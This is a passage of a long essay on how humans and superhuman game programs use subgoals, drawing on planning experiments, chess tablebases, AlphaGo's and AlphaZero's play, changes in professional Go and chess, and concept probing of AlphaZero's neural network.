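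The experiment used 30 maps of eight places each, drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. Each participant learned one map by making 60 trips on a computer. During a trip the screen showed only the connections from the current place, and after every fourth trip it showed the whole map. The places were arranged in random order around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate the length of a route. Half the trips were single steps, which the software chose to even out how often participants visited each place, because they might otherwise have named the most familiar places as subgoals.

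Participants then looked at ten trips and named a place they would visit along the way. They looked at the same trips again and named the place they would set as a subgoal, if any. Correa and colleagues analysed 806 of the 952 people who finished. They excluded people who averaged more than 1.75 times the necessary number of moves on the longer trips in the second half of training.

The table gives the improvement of six models over random guessing in predicting the answers, as a likelihood-ratio statistic. Higher numbers are better.

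| Model | Place to set as a subgoal | Place to visit on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shortest routes through a place | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Search cost, gradually deeper search | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Search cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Clusters of closely connected places | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| Search cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 |

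Among the models that derive subgoals from a purpose they might serve, the one that best fits participants' choices assumes a search that looks one step ahead, then starts again and looks two steps ahead, and so on. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot described something similar in chess players. A simple rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fits even better. Its choices closely match the search model's and take much less computation to produce. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as an approximation. However, even this rule requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which the participants probably did not do.

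These results support Griffiths on which subgoals people choose, though the evidence has weaknesses. Participants were told during training that subgoals might be helpful, and most of the data are their own reports, given minutes after the trips. The reports match the actual routes only loosely. When a participant had taken one of several shortest routes, the subgoal they named lay on it in 75.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

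The 2020 paper discusses an earlier experiment by other researchers in which people had to place a bus stop on a map. Most put it at a bottleneck between two groups of places, although, according to the model, no subgoal on that map reduced the computation needed for breadth-first search. Correa and colleagues suggest that the bus-stop question may measure something other than planning. Neither paper tests Griffiths's stronger claim, since nobody gave the participants more computation to see whether they stopped using subgoals.

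### Perfect play from a table

Endgame tablebases come closer to a test, because a program does all the computation before play begins. It first lists every position with the chosen pieces in which Black is checkmated. It then finds the positions in which White can give mate on the next move, the positions in which Black cannot prevent this, and so on backwards until no more can be added. A program that plays from the finished table doesn't search. It looks up the move that leads to the quickest mate when it is winning, and the move that delays mate the longest when it is losing.

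In 1991 Lewis Stiller used this method to analyse rook and knight against two knights. Experts would not expect so small an advantage to win, yet the stronger side wins 78% of the positions. In the longest win, White needs 243 moves to reach a simpler ending. When both sides instead play for or against the fastest mate, the longest win takes 262 moves, which *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists as 523 single turns, 262 by White and 261 by Black. Grandmasters who replay the moves find no plan in them. *Chess Endgame Records* also lists a seven-piece win of 1,097 turns, or 549 moves. Both wins would be draws in a tournament, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

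People have also played against such a table. Chess writers had known since the eighteenth century that queen against rook is almost always a win for the queen, but they thought the win was easier than it is. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed a table for this ending and had his chess machine Belle use it to defend with the rook. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players who called the win easy and then repeatedly failed. It dates these challenges to the early 1980s, but the two recorded games by Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, are from 1978.

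In the first game Browne could have won the rook or given mate within 31 moves, 19 fewer than the fifty-move rule allows. After 45 moves he saw that he would not do either in time and accepted a draw. He then studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX points to the last 16 moves of that second game, in which Browne repeatedly put Belle in zugzwang, where any move makes the player's position worse.

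Human players defending with a rook against a queen usually keep the rook close to their king, because a queen can often attack a king and a distant rook at the same time. This rule is sound in most positions, but sometimes the defence that lasts longest is to move the rook far away, to a square where the queen cannot trap it. The chess computer Belle had no such rule and looked up the move that would delay defeat the longest.

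The modern method for the player with the queen is a series of subgoals. White drives the enemy king towards the edge, breaks up one defensive set-up after another, and reaches a position known since 1777 in which Black must lose the rook. At the hardest stage, White has to move the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board, which few players would find without having learned it. Some of the recommended lines take longer than the table's moves but are more systematic, so people find them easier to follow. Browne's games are consistent with this, since his subgoals took too many moves in the first game and just few enough in the second.

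Programs that use endgame tablebases sometimes play for an intermediate result, so tablebases don't show that subgoals are useless to machines. Some tables count the moves to the next capture or promotion instead of to mate. This can delay the win. In one position, a program following such a table captures a rook and mates on the third move, although it could have mated on the second. Other tables count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, which makes it easier to apply the fifty-move rule. For seven pieces, a table of that kind takes up 18.4 terabytes, while one that counts the moves to mate takes up 140. The two also store their data differently, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference, but an intermediate target can still be useful to programmers who are short of space.

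### What faster machines should be expected to do

No machine can treat all of chess this way. Chess begins with 32 pieces, and complete tables so far cover positions with at most seven. With eight pieces there are about 38 quadrillion positions, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Every physical player, including the strongest program, has limited computation, so none is the unlimited planner in Griffiths's argument. The question for real machines is how their subgoals change as they get faster.

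With more computation, subgoals can be further apart. Suppose the puzzle with 10 choices per move is 36 moves long. A player who can examine 1,000 sequences at a time can search three moves ahead and needs 11 subgoals. A machine a million times faster can search only nine moves ahead, because each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so it still needs three subgoals.

Speed also affects which subgoals are worth using. Suppose a player of the 12-move puzzle loses one point for each move and one point for every million sequences examined. The player loses 12 points for the moves and a million for the search by planning straight to the goal, but only 16.04 points in total by using the subgoals on the 16-move solution, so those subgoals are worth using. A machine a million times faster loses only 13 points by planning straight to the goal but still loses 16 with those subgoals, so it should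 drop them. But if it already knows three subgoals on the shortest solution, it should use them, because it then loses barely more than 12 points. A faster machine therefore has reason to give up subgoals that lead off the best path, but to keep those on it as long as searching carries any penalty.

The best subgoals also depend on how a machine searches, even when the puzzle and the final goal stay the same. The 2020 paper applies its model to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. With breadth-first search, the best three subgoals are a bottleneck position and two positions near it. With A\* search and an estimate of how much rearranging remains, they are three bottlenecks spread across the whole puzzle, because the better-informed search can cover the longer distances between them.

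A machine may also save computation without subgoals. AlphaZero's search relies on its network's evaluations, so it never has to pick a position to aim for. Limited computation explains why a player needs some kind of shortcut, but that doesn't mean the shortcut has to be a subgoal.

Griffiths accepts that some machines will face human limits. He expects a space probe that has to act on its own, with little power and a slow connection to Earth, to have some human characteristics. A chess program in a data centre is much less constrained. A StarCraft program is in between, because the game continues while it computes.

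### Computation cannot replace observation

A chess player who is unsure how a position would end with perfect play has not calculated far enough, but in a game of imperfect information, even perfect calculation may not reveal what the opponent has.

Suppose an opponent holds one card from a well-shuffled deck and has not yet acted. A player can calculate only from what they have already seen. If that only rules out the visible cards, more computing power can help the player work out the exact odds of each remaining card, but not which one the opponent holds.

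In Fog of War chess, a variant of chess, each player sees only some of the opponent's pieces. Gehnen and Stannat prove in *Endgames in Fog of War Chess* that a king and queen can still force a win against a lone king, but a king and rook, which normally suffice in ordinary chess, are not guaranteed to win. The obstacle is hidden information rather than the complexity of the ending, since an ordinary tablebase for three pieces fits into about 50 kilobytes. The proof concerns the best that any strategy can do, so a faster computer would not help.

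Griffiths's argument therefore applies to subgoals that make planning easier, such as finishing one side of the cube. It gives no reason to expect stronger machines to stop scouting, because scouting provides information that planning cannot, and it can be worthwhile even for a perfect player.

More computation can still reduce the amount of scouting a player needs. An opponent's visible actions often reveal something about what is hidden, and a player who reasons better can learn more from the same observation. For example, a StarCraft player who reasons well and sees that the enemy has collected no gas can rule out many buildings without scouting again. This works only to the extent that the opponent's visible actions depend on what is hidden, and a good opponent will try to make the same visible moves under different plans.

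Limited computation may also help explain why many players scout at a fixed moment, since the habit saves them from working out whether each trip is worthwhile.

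## How did Go and chess strategy change after AlphaGo and AlphaZero?

In Go and chess, both players can see the whole board, so strong play cannot require scouting, but both games have long traditions of advice about what to aim for. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play alone, and AlphaZero, which did the same for chess. These programs' games let us compare human advice with the play of stronger players.

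### What Go players used to aim for

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 choices at each move and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech account of the 2016 match. Nobody can calculate that far, so players have relied on intermediate aims.

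Go players usually start in the corners, move on to the sides and leave the centre for last, because territory takes fewer stones to surround when the edge of the board forms part of its boundary. Walling off a square of nine points takes six stones in a corner, nine on a side and twelve in the centre. A stone on the third line secures more territory along the edge than one on the fourth line, but the fourth-line stone has more influence, meaning it helps more in later fights towards the centre. Players also learn joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that are supposed to leave both sides equally well off.

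### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players often used this kind of move against a stone on the third line. But playing it one line higher lets White push along the fourth line and take the territory underneath, which most professionals thought was far too much to give away.

Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that almost all the commentators said no human would play the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but he later said the move had changed his mind and called AlphaGo creative. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. They could estimate this because researchers had first trained AlphaGo to copy the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs,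 before having it play against itself (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo chose a move that was very unlikely under its own model of human play.

A move's rarity is weak evidence that humans can't find it. AlphaGo put the odds of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and it gave the same odds to a move that Lee played in the fourth game, the only one he won. Move 37 also has an aim that Go players can recognise, which is to trade territory for influence in the centre. The professionals were shocked by how much territory Black gave up.

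### Winning and winning by more

Human Go players generally try to gain as many points as they can, because a large lead leaves room for later mistakes. AlphaGo instead maximised its chance of winning and played safe once it was ahead, as *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, explains. If one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and another wins by 20 points 80% of the time, a program of this kind plays the first. The size of a lead is only a rough sign of who will win, whereas AlphaGo could estimate its chance of winning directly.

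KataGo, a free program that many professionals now train with, considers the expected margin as well as the chance of winning. The margin is most useful when the chance of winning is nearly the same for every move. In July 2026 KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, who started each game with two extra stones on the board. The broadcast of the second game gave him a 99% chance of winning at the outset and a lead of about 18.5 points, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. In KataGo's position, almost every move is about equally likely to lose, and reducing the deficit from 18 points to 15 may barely change the estimated chance of winning, even though it is progress. Improving the margin, a human subgoal that AlphaGo could do without, is therefore useful to another superhuman program in a different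 situation.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and in what order

AlphaGo Zero is better evidence than AlphaGo because its training used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, taking around 0.4 seconds per move.

| Hours of training | Play |
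|---|---|
| 3 | Captures stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 10 | Prefers a weak corner sequence |
| 19 | Shows the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups alive |
| 36 | Is stronger than the version that beat Lee |
| 47 | Plays the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | Plays a balanced game with several battles, decided by half a point |
| 72 | Beats the version that beat Lee by 100 games to 0 |

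In a 3-3 invasion, one player has a stone on the 4-4 point of a corner, on the fourth line from each edge, and the other plays inside it on the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets a small territory in the corner, and the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Human professionals knew the invasion well, but the usual advice was to wait, because the wall seemed worth more than the corner while the board was still mostly empty. Programs often invade within the first few moves. They also tend to omit some of the follow-up moves in the old sequence, which leaves the wall weaker and the invader free to play elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero first played a version that was common among professionals and later played a new variation more often.

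Silver and colleagues list many other human concepts that the program arrived at without help, including territory, influence, good shape and the initiative. Territory is not very informative, because a player wins by controlling more of the board. Influence and shape are more informative, because neither appears in the rules. However, people identified these concepts by looking at the games, so the list is evidence about how the program plays but not about its internal representations.

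To compare self-play with human teaching, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had learned from human games, by 89 games to 11. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of strength in Go, and a program can become this strong without human examples.

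AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders surprisingly late in its training, although human beginners learn them in one of their first lessons. A ladder starts when a group has only one empty point next to it, so the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. The owner can add a stone to gain a second empty point, but the opponent may be able to fill one of the two and renew the threat. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until the group runs into the edge and is captured, or reaches a friendly stone and escapes. Beginners can often see the outcome by tracing a diagonal with a finger.

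A likely reason is that partly understanding a ladder doesn't help. A ladder across the board can last more than 50 moves, and a single stone at the far end decides the result, so someone who can follow only the first ten moves knows no more about the result than someone who can follow none. The program's search spread 1,600 simulations over many possible continuations, so it would rarely have followed a single line that far until the network had learned to favour the right moves. A person doesn't need to search, because a teacher can explain the pattern in a sentence.

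Programs other than AlphaGo Zero also had difficulty with ladders. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, came with a set of hard ladder positions for testing programs. It also found that doubling the search still made its final program about 200 Elo points stronger, enough to win about three games in four against the version with less search, so even this very strong program was limited by computation.

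Any strong Go player has to know how a ladder will end, because misjudging one can lose a large group. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in its training, which suggests that human lessons teach them first because they are easy to teach.

### Edge pawns and sacrifices in chess

Chess beginners learn to bring out their knights and bishops, fight for the centre, castle early and leave the edge pawns alone. Moving an edge pawn early uses a turn that could have brought out a piece, and it can weaken the shelter around the king.

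AlphaZero often pushed an edge pawn two squares, with moves such as a4 and h4. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions this tendency, citing *Game Changer* (2019), an analysis of AlphaZero's games by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the chess player Natasha Regan. Suppose Black has castled on the right-hand side and White's edge pawn reaches h6, where it attacks g7, a square next to the black king. If Black can't remove the pawn, the king has one fewer escape square for the rest of the game, which makes later attacks more dangerous. The benefit comes slowly, which is one reason a player who can see only a few moves ahead might consider these moves a waste of time.

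Sadler and Regan also describe AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices. Before giving up a piece, human players usually want to see what they will get for it, such as checkmate or the return of the material within a few moves. AlphaZero gave up pawns and pieces with no such return in sight, to make its other pieces more active or to leave the opponent's pieces with few useful moves. It did this because material counts only so far as it affects the program's estimate of the final result. If keeping a bishop leads to an expected result of 0.10 and giving it up leads to 0.25, AlphaZero gives it up.

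Material still matters. In a 2020 study of chess variants, Tomašev and colleagues estimated the average value of each piece in AlphaZero's games. With a pawn counted as 1, a knight was worth about 3.05, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. These averages are close to the traditional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. AlphaZero was better at recognising positions in which a piece's value differs from its average.

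Fighting for the centre also remained a goal. In the original AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report that the program independently discovered the 12 openings most common in a large online database of human games and played each of them frequently during training, though its preferences changed over time. Most of these openings contest the centre from the first few moves. King safety remained important too, since many of the edge-pawn advances and sacrifices are attacks on the enemy king.

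In one position from the study by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's judgement differs from that of most players in a way that is harder to reduce to a rule. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on the right side of the board. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the left, the only plan that keeps an advantage. Attacking, retreating and regrouping are all familiar ideas, but Schut and colleagues conjecture that humans learn which ideas belong to which kinds of position, and so fail to consider some that would work. AlphaZero started training without such expectations.

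### Changes in human play

Go professionals copied the programs on a large scale, which they would have had no reason to do if the programs had merely played strangely. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It compares the first eight alternating moves in each corner before and after February 2017, when the first strong AI program, Leela, became publicly available.

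The corner sequences that had been most popular before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The new favorite had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of all corner sequences. For 15 years the four most common sequences together had accounted for 8 to 13% of the total, and this share rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also found that a standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common sequences to 20.

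The strongest professionals changed the most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Joseki have always been meant to give both players an even result, and by a program's estimate the new sequences come closer to that. The study has no comparison group that went without AI, but another cause seems unlikely because the old pattern had been stable for so long and the change was so sudden.

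*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths, examines whether professionals also began to play better. Griffiths is the researcher who traced human subgoals to limited computation. He and his colleagues used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, which took 58 billion simulated positions. For each move, they compared the estimated chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's. If KataGo's move would have given a 52% chance and the human's gave 49%, the human lost three percentage points.

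Researchers found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were not in any earlier recorded game. According to Scientific American, these new moves contributed more to the improvement than familiar ones did after the programs' victories. The researchers tested whether players had memorised the programs' sequences and concluded that this could not completely explain the improvement.

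TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues instead in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data suggest AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. A weakness in the method makes this reading possible. Moves are scored with KataGo, which modern players also learn from, so a player who memorises the openings it rates highest will score better without understanding anything new. KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its evaluations are probably right in most cases, and the openings probably did improve. It is less certain that professionals got better at judging positions they had never studied.

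The 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo shows how much can depend on preparation. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner, three spaces away from Shin's stone. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin thought the move might have been a mistake worth about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost. In the second game, KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point. Shin chose a long and complex version of a sequence known as the AlphaGo joseki, and the two sides played 53 moves in under six minutes, settling about a quarter of the board. Lantz's *go lives* reports that Shin won that game and the next.

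Shin Jin-seo's sequence came from machines, but his choice to play it makes sense as a human subgoal, a way to cope with limited calculation. He was ahead and KataGo could calculate better, so he benefited from leaving it less of the board to complicate. A perfect player with the same lead would have no reason to simplify.

Something similar may explain why professionals now fight more in the centre. In 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, a South Korean newspaper report, an official of the Korea Baduk Association says that players follow the programs' sequences for as long as they can, leave them when they no longer understand them, and often end up in a fight in the centre. This explanation doesn't require players to have learned from the programs to value the centre more highly, so a change in human style after AlphaGo is poor evidence of what the programs aim for.

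Even Shin Jin-seo, who studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, plays the program's suggested move only 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to 羊城晚报. Some of his other moves are surely just as good as the program's.

There is much less evidence about human chess. Schut and colleagues say researchers have only begun to examine whether people have adopted AlphaZero's ideas, and they mention a 2022 study of the question by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta. A clean comparison would be difficult because chess players had trained with superhuman programs for years before AlphaZero. Go professionals got their first such programs within about a year of AlphaGo's victory over Lee.

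### The probe

Go has one subgoal that closely resembles scouting. A probe, which Japanese players call *yosu-miru*, is a move played to see how the opponent will answer. Typically, a player places a stone inside an area that the opponent mostly controls, where the opponent has more than one reasonable answer. The player then decides what to do next based on the answer, and may well abandon the stone.

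A probe can be the best move even for a perfect player, who seems to have nothing to learn from it because nothing on the board is hidden. Suppose White controls a corner and Black has two plans, to build territory outside it or to make a living group inside it. White has time to protect against only one of them. The table gives invented values for the points Black gains.

| Black's plan | White has protected the corner | White has protected the outside |
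|---|---|---|
| Build outside | 4 | 0 |
| Live in the corner | 0 | 6 |

If Black starts with either plan, White protects against it and Black gains nothing. If Black probes first, White has to decide which side to protect before Black has chosen a plan. Protecting the corner gives up 4 points and protecting the outside gives up 6, so White protects the corner and Black builds outside. Suppose the probe itself costs Black 1 point, perhaps because the exchange removes some later threat. Black still comes out 3 points ahead. In general, with *b* as Black's plan, *w* as White's answer and *u* as Black's gain, a probe that costs *c* is worth

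min<sub>*w*</sub> max<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*b*, *w*) − max<sub>*b*</sub> min<sub>*w*</sub> *u*(*b*, *w*) − *c*

The first term is what Black gets by choosing after White, and the second is what Black gets by choosing before White. Here the result is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3.

A perfect Black player knows before playing the probe that White will protect the corner, so the probe's value of information is zero. Its whole benefit comes from making White commit when White would prefer to wait. A StarCraft scout, by contrast, finds out which building the opponent has already chosen.

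This determines when Black should probe. If Black waits until the stones around the corner have made one plan clearly better, White will know which side to protect. Our example assumes that White has to answer, but if Black probes too early, White may do better to ignore the probe and play somewhere more valuable.

Human players have other reasons to probe, such as reducing how much they have to analyse. Once the opponent answers, the player can ignore the continuations that would have followed other answers. This helps any player with limited computation, including a program with a clock, although the player still has to compare the possible answers roughly before deciding whether the probe is worth playing.

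Players also probe to learn about the opponent. A timid answer may show that the opponent is afraid of a fight or thinks they are ahead. Only a fallible opponent has such weaknesses to find. A program designed for exploitative play could use them, but AlphaGo Zero's search can't, because it uses the same network to choose moves for both sides and so treats every opponent as a copy of itself.

The probe also complicates the test for scouting in StarCraft, which was whether a player's later choices depend on what they saw. In Go, a perfect player's later choices depend on the opponent's reply to a probe, even though they learn nothing from it. Choi and colleagues count corner sequences, and Shin and colleagues score individual moves, but neither study measures how often strong programs probe. The argument that strong programs should sometimes probe is based on the structure of the game.

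### Did the machines drop human subgoals or correct them?

Griffiths thinks Go programs seem alien because they choose moves for a small expected advantage many moves later, without any nearer subgoal. Professionals still don't understand many of the programs' moves after ten years of study, according to 세계일보.

On the other reading, the programs play for much the same things as humans but estimate the value of each more accurately. Move 37 implied a higher value for influence than professionals would have given it, and early 3-3 invasions implied a lower value for the defender's wall. AlphaZero's sacrifices implied a higher value for active pieces in certain positions, though its average piece values are close to the traditional ones. This much agreement would be surprising if the programs had dropped the human subgoals altogether.

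Schut and colleagues point out that people analyzing AlphaZero's games describe what they see using concepts they already have. The second reading has the same weakness. Almost any Go move can be described as a trade of territory for influence, so a description found after the game is weak evidence that the concept explains the move. The evidence would be stronger if players could use the corrected values to predict the programs' moves in new positions.

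The two readings also fit different kinds of advice. Most human ideas about what makes a position good have survived, including corners, influence, the centre, king safety and material. The advice that failed mostly told players which moves not to consider, such as invading a corner early, advancing the edge pawns or giving up a piece before they could see the return. These rules save humans from analysing moves that are usually bad, but they lose their value for a player who can tell when those moves are good.

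In Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, Shin Jin-seo describes something closer to a change of aims. He says he used to play for fights, and that he tried to become more like the programs after seeing that they played only to win. Fighting had been partly a matter of taste for him, but a program trained only on wins and losses gets no reward for a fight that doesn't help it win.

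## Do superhuman game networks still use human concepts?

People can describe almost any move by a superhuman program in human terms, so watching AlphaZero play cannot settle whether it shares human concepts. Its neural network offers more direct evidence. The network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, transforms that list in 20 successive layers, and then produces move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result. Each layer has 16,384 numbers, called activations, and none has a label such as "king safety".

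In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the network's activations for human concepts. Their team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

### How concept probing works

The researcher first writes the concept as a function that gives a number for every position. For the "bishop pair", the function gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For mobility, it scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. McGrath and colleagues took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation formula contains human chess knowledge, and wrote another 116 themselves.

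They then drew 100,000 games at random from a large database. For the positions in these games, they calculated the value of each concept and recorded the network's activations. The next step was to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activations in one layer:

*g*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*

Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** gives each activation a weight, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. The chess network doesn't change during this training.

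Finally, they tested the probe on 30,000 positions it had not been trained on. For concepts measured on a scale, the test score is

*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors total a quarter of those from guessing the average.

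The probe has to be simple because the position already contains all the information. A powerful enough probe could itself compute which king is in danger, even from a network that had learned nothing. A simple probe succeeds only if the network has already done most of the computation. McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. When a concept is much easier to predict from the trained network than from either of these, the difference must come from training.

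### Which human concepts the probes found

Many concepts passed this test. The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. They also accurately predicted whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Recognising a mating threat requires looking a move ahead, so the network does a little planning before the search begins.

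In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors on the overall score were worst, it scored White much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation formula doesn't have to account for the capture because its search continues until the exchange is finished, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for it. What a network needs to represent therefore depends partly on the search it works with.

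The probes did badly on many pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and fairly badly on Stockfish's general score for threats. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer, earlier version of the study, discusses why a probe might fail even when the network has the relevant information. Most positions have more pawns than other pieces, so information about pawns may be spread over more activations than the penalty allows the probe to use. Stockfish's threat score combines a list of threats with an estimate of how serious each one is. The probes predicted some specific threats well, so AlphaZero may recognise the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently.

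As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's threat score first became easier to predict from its activations and then harder. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the piece count for features of the position, also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The probes cannot distinguish between two explanations for these declines. The network may have first learned rough values like the human ones and then corrected them, or the early layers may use the information for some further calculation, after which the later layers no longer need it.

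### The order in which the concepts appeared

Many probes remained inaccurate until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. To see which concepts mattered for the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its estimate of the result, *v*, from six of Stockfish's concepts:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*c*<sub>6</sub> + *b*)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and each weight *w* measures how strongly its concept *c* goes with a higher estimate. Material and space were the first concepts to improve the prediction, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to improve it only after 8,000 steps and became important around 32,000.

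Before seeing these results, Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by studying games between versions of the program from different stages of training. He thought that the version with 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions. The version with 32,000 steps judged it well and won all 100 games against the earlier one. By 64,000 steps, the program judged king safety better and made long-term sacrifices that the previous version underestimated. By 128,000 steps, it often recognized which attacks would fail, so it sometimes accepted the sacrificed material, defended and won. Probes of the activations suggest the same order, which makes Kramnik's description harder to dismiss, even though a grandmaster inevitably describes games in human terms.

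Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first. Material may be the easiest useful sign of who is winning, so this similarity doesn't mean that the program learned the way humans do. A player who is a queen ahead usually wins even without understanding king safety, but an exposed king matters only if the opponent has enough pieces left to attack it.

### Different routes to the same openings

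Before training, AlphaZero's network assigns equal probability to all 20 possible first moves, and training narrows the choice. Human players, by contrast, began with a strong preference for one move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and added alternatives over the centuries.

McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, where *n* bits is the variety of a choice between 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely moves. During training, AlphaZero's variety fell from 4.32 bits (20 moves) to an average of 2.86 (about seven). In human games, it rose from 0.33 bits (just over one move) between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 (fewer than four) in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is rough because the database has only 135 games from the early period and AlphaZero's training added random variation to its play.

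Most of AlphaZero's standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, soon after it had learned the basic value of the pieces. The combined probability of the four most popular human replies to the king's pawn advance rose from 20% at the start to 80% by the end of this period.

Later in the game, AlphaZero's preferences could depend on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, each side advances the king's pawn and brings out a knight, and White's bishop then attacks Black's knight. Black has two main replies, which many players now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points.

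| Training run | Black brings out the other knight | Black challenges the bishop with an edge pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each program strongly prefers one of two replies, and the programs are evenly split between them. If researchers had trained only a program that prefers to bring out the knight, they might have concluded that superhuman players have a strong reason for that move. Programs that learn by self-play can apparently develop habits that have as little to do with strength as the custom of starting a Go game in the upper right corner.

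### A readable concept may not be used

A probe only detects a correlation. Suppose a network counts the enemy pieces near its king. Kings with many enemy pieces nearby are usually in danger, so a probe for king safety might do well even if the network represents nothing more general than that count. Testing on new positions doesn't solve the problem, because the two quantities are correlated there too.

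Even if the network represents king safety, its later layers may not use it. The formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate from Stockfish's concepts doesn't settle this, because it too shows only correlations. Researchers could find out by altering the activations, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this could produce a combination of activations that never occurs in play, and the network's calculations might then make no sense.

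In the 2023 study of AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans discussed earlier, Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations and amplified it, which changed the program's moves. This is better evidence that the network uses the concept than a probe can provide. It is most convincing when the new moves fit the concept, since any large enough disturbance might change a move.

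Using a concept is also different from having it as a goal. A weather forecaster uses air pressure to predict rain without wanting the pressure to be high. AlphaZero's network may likewise use king safety to predict who will win. Its search favours moves that lead to positions where the network predicts a good result, so the program will often protect its king, as a human with that subgoal would. When protecting the king would make a win less likely, a player with king safety as a fixed goal might protect it anyway, but AlphaZero would choose another move.

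### Looking for concepts that humans lack

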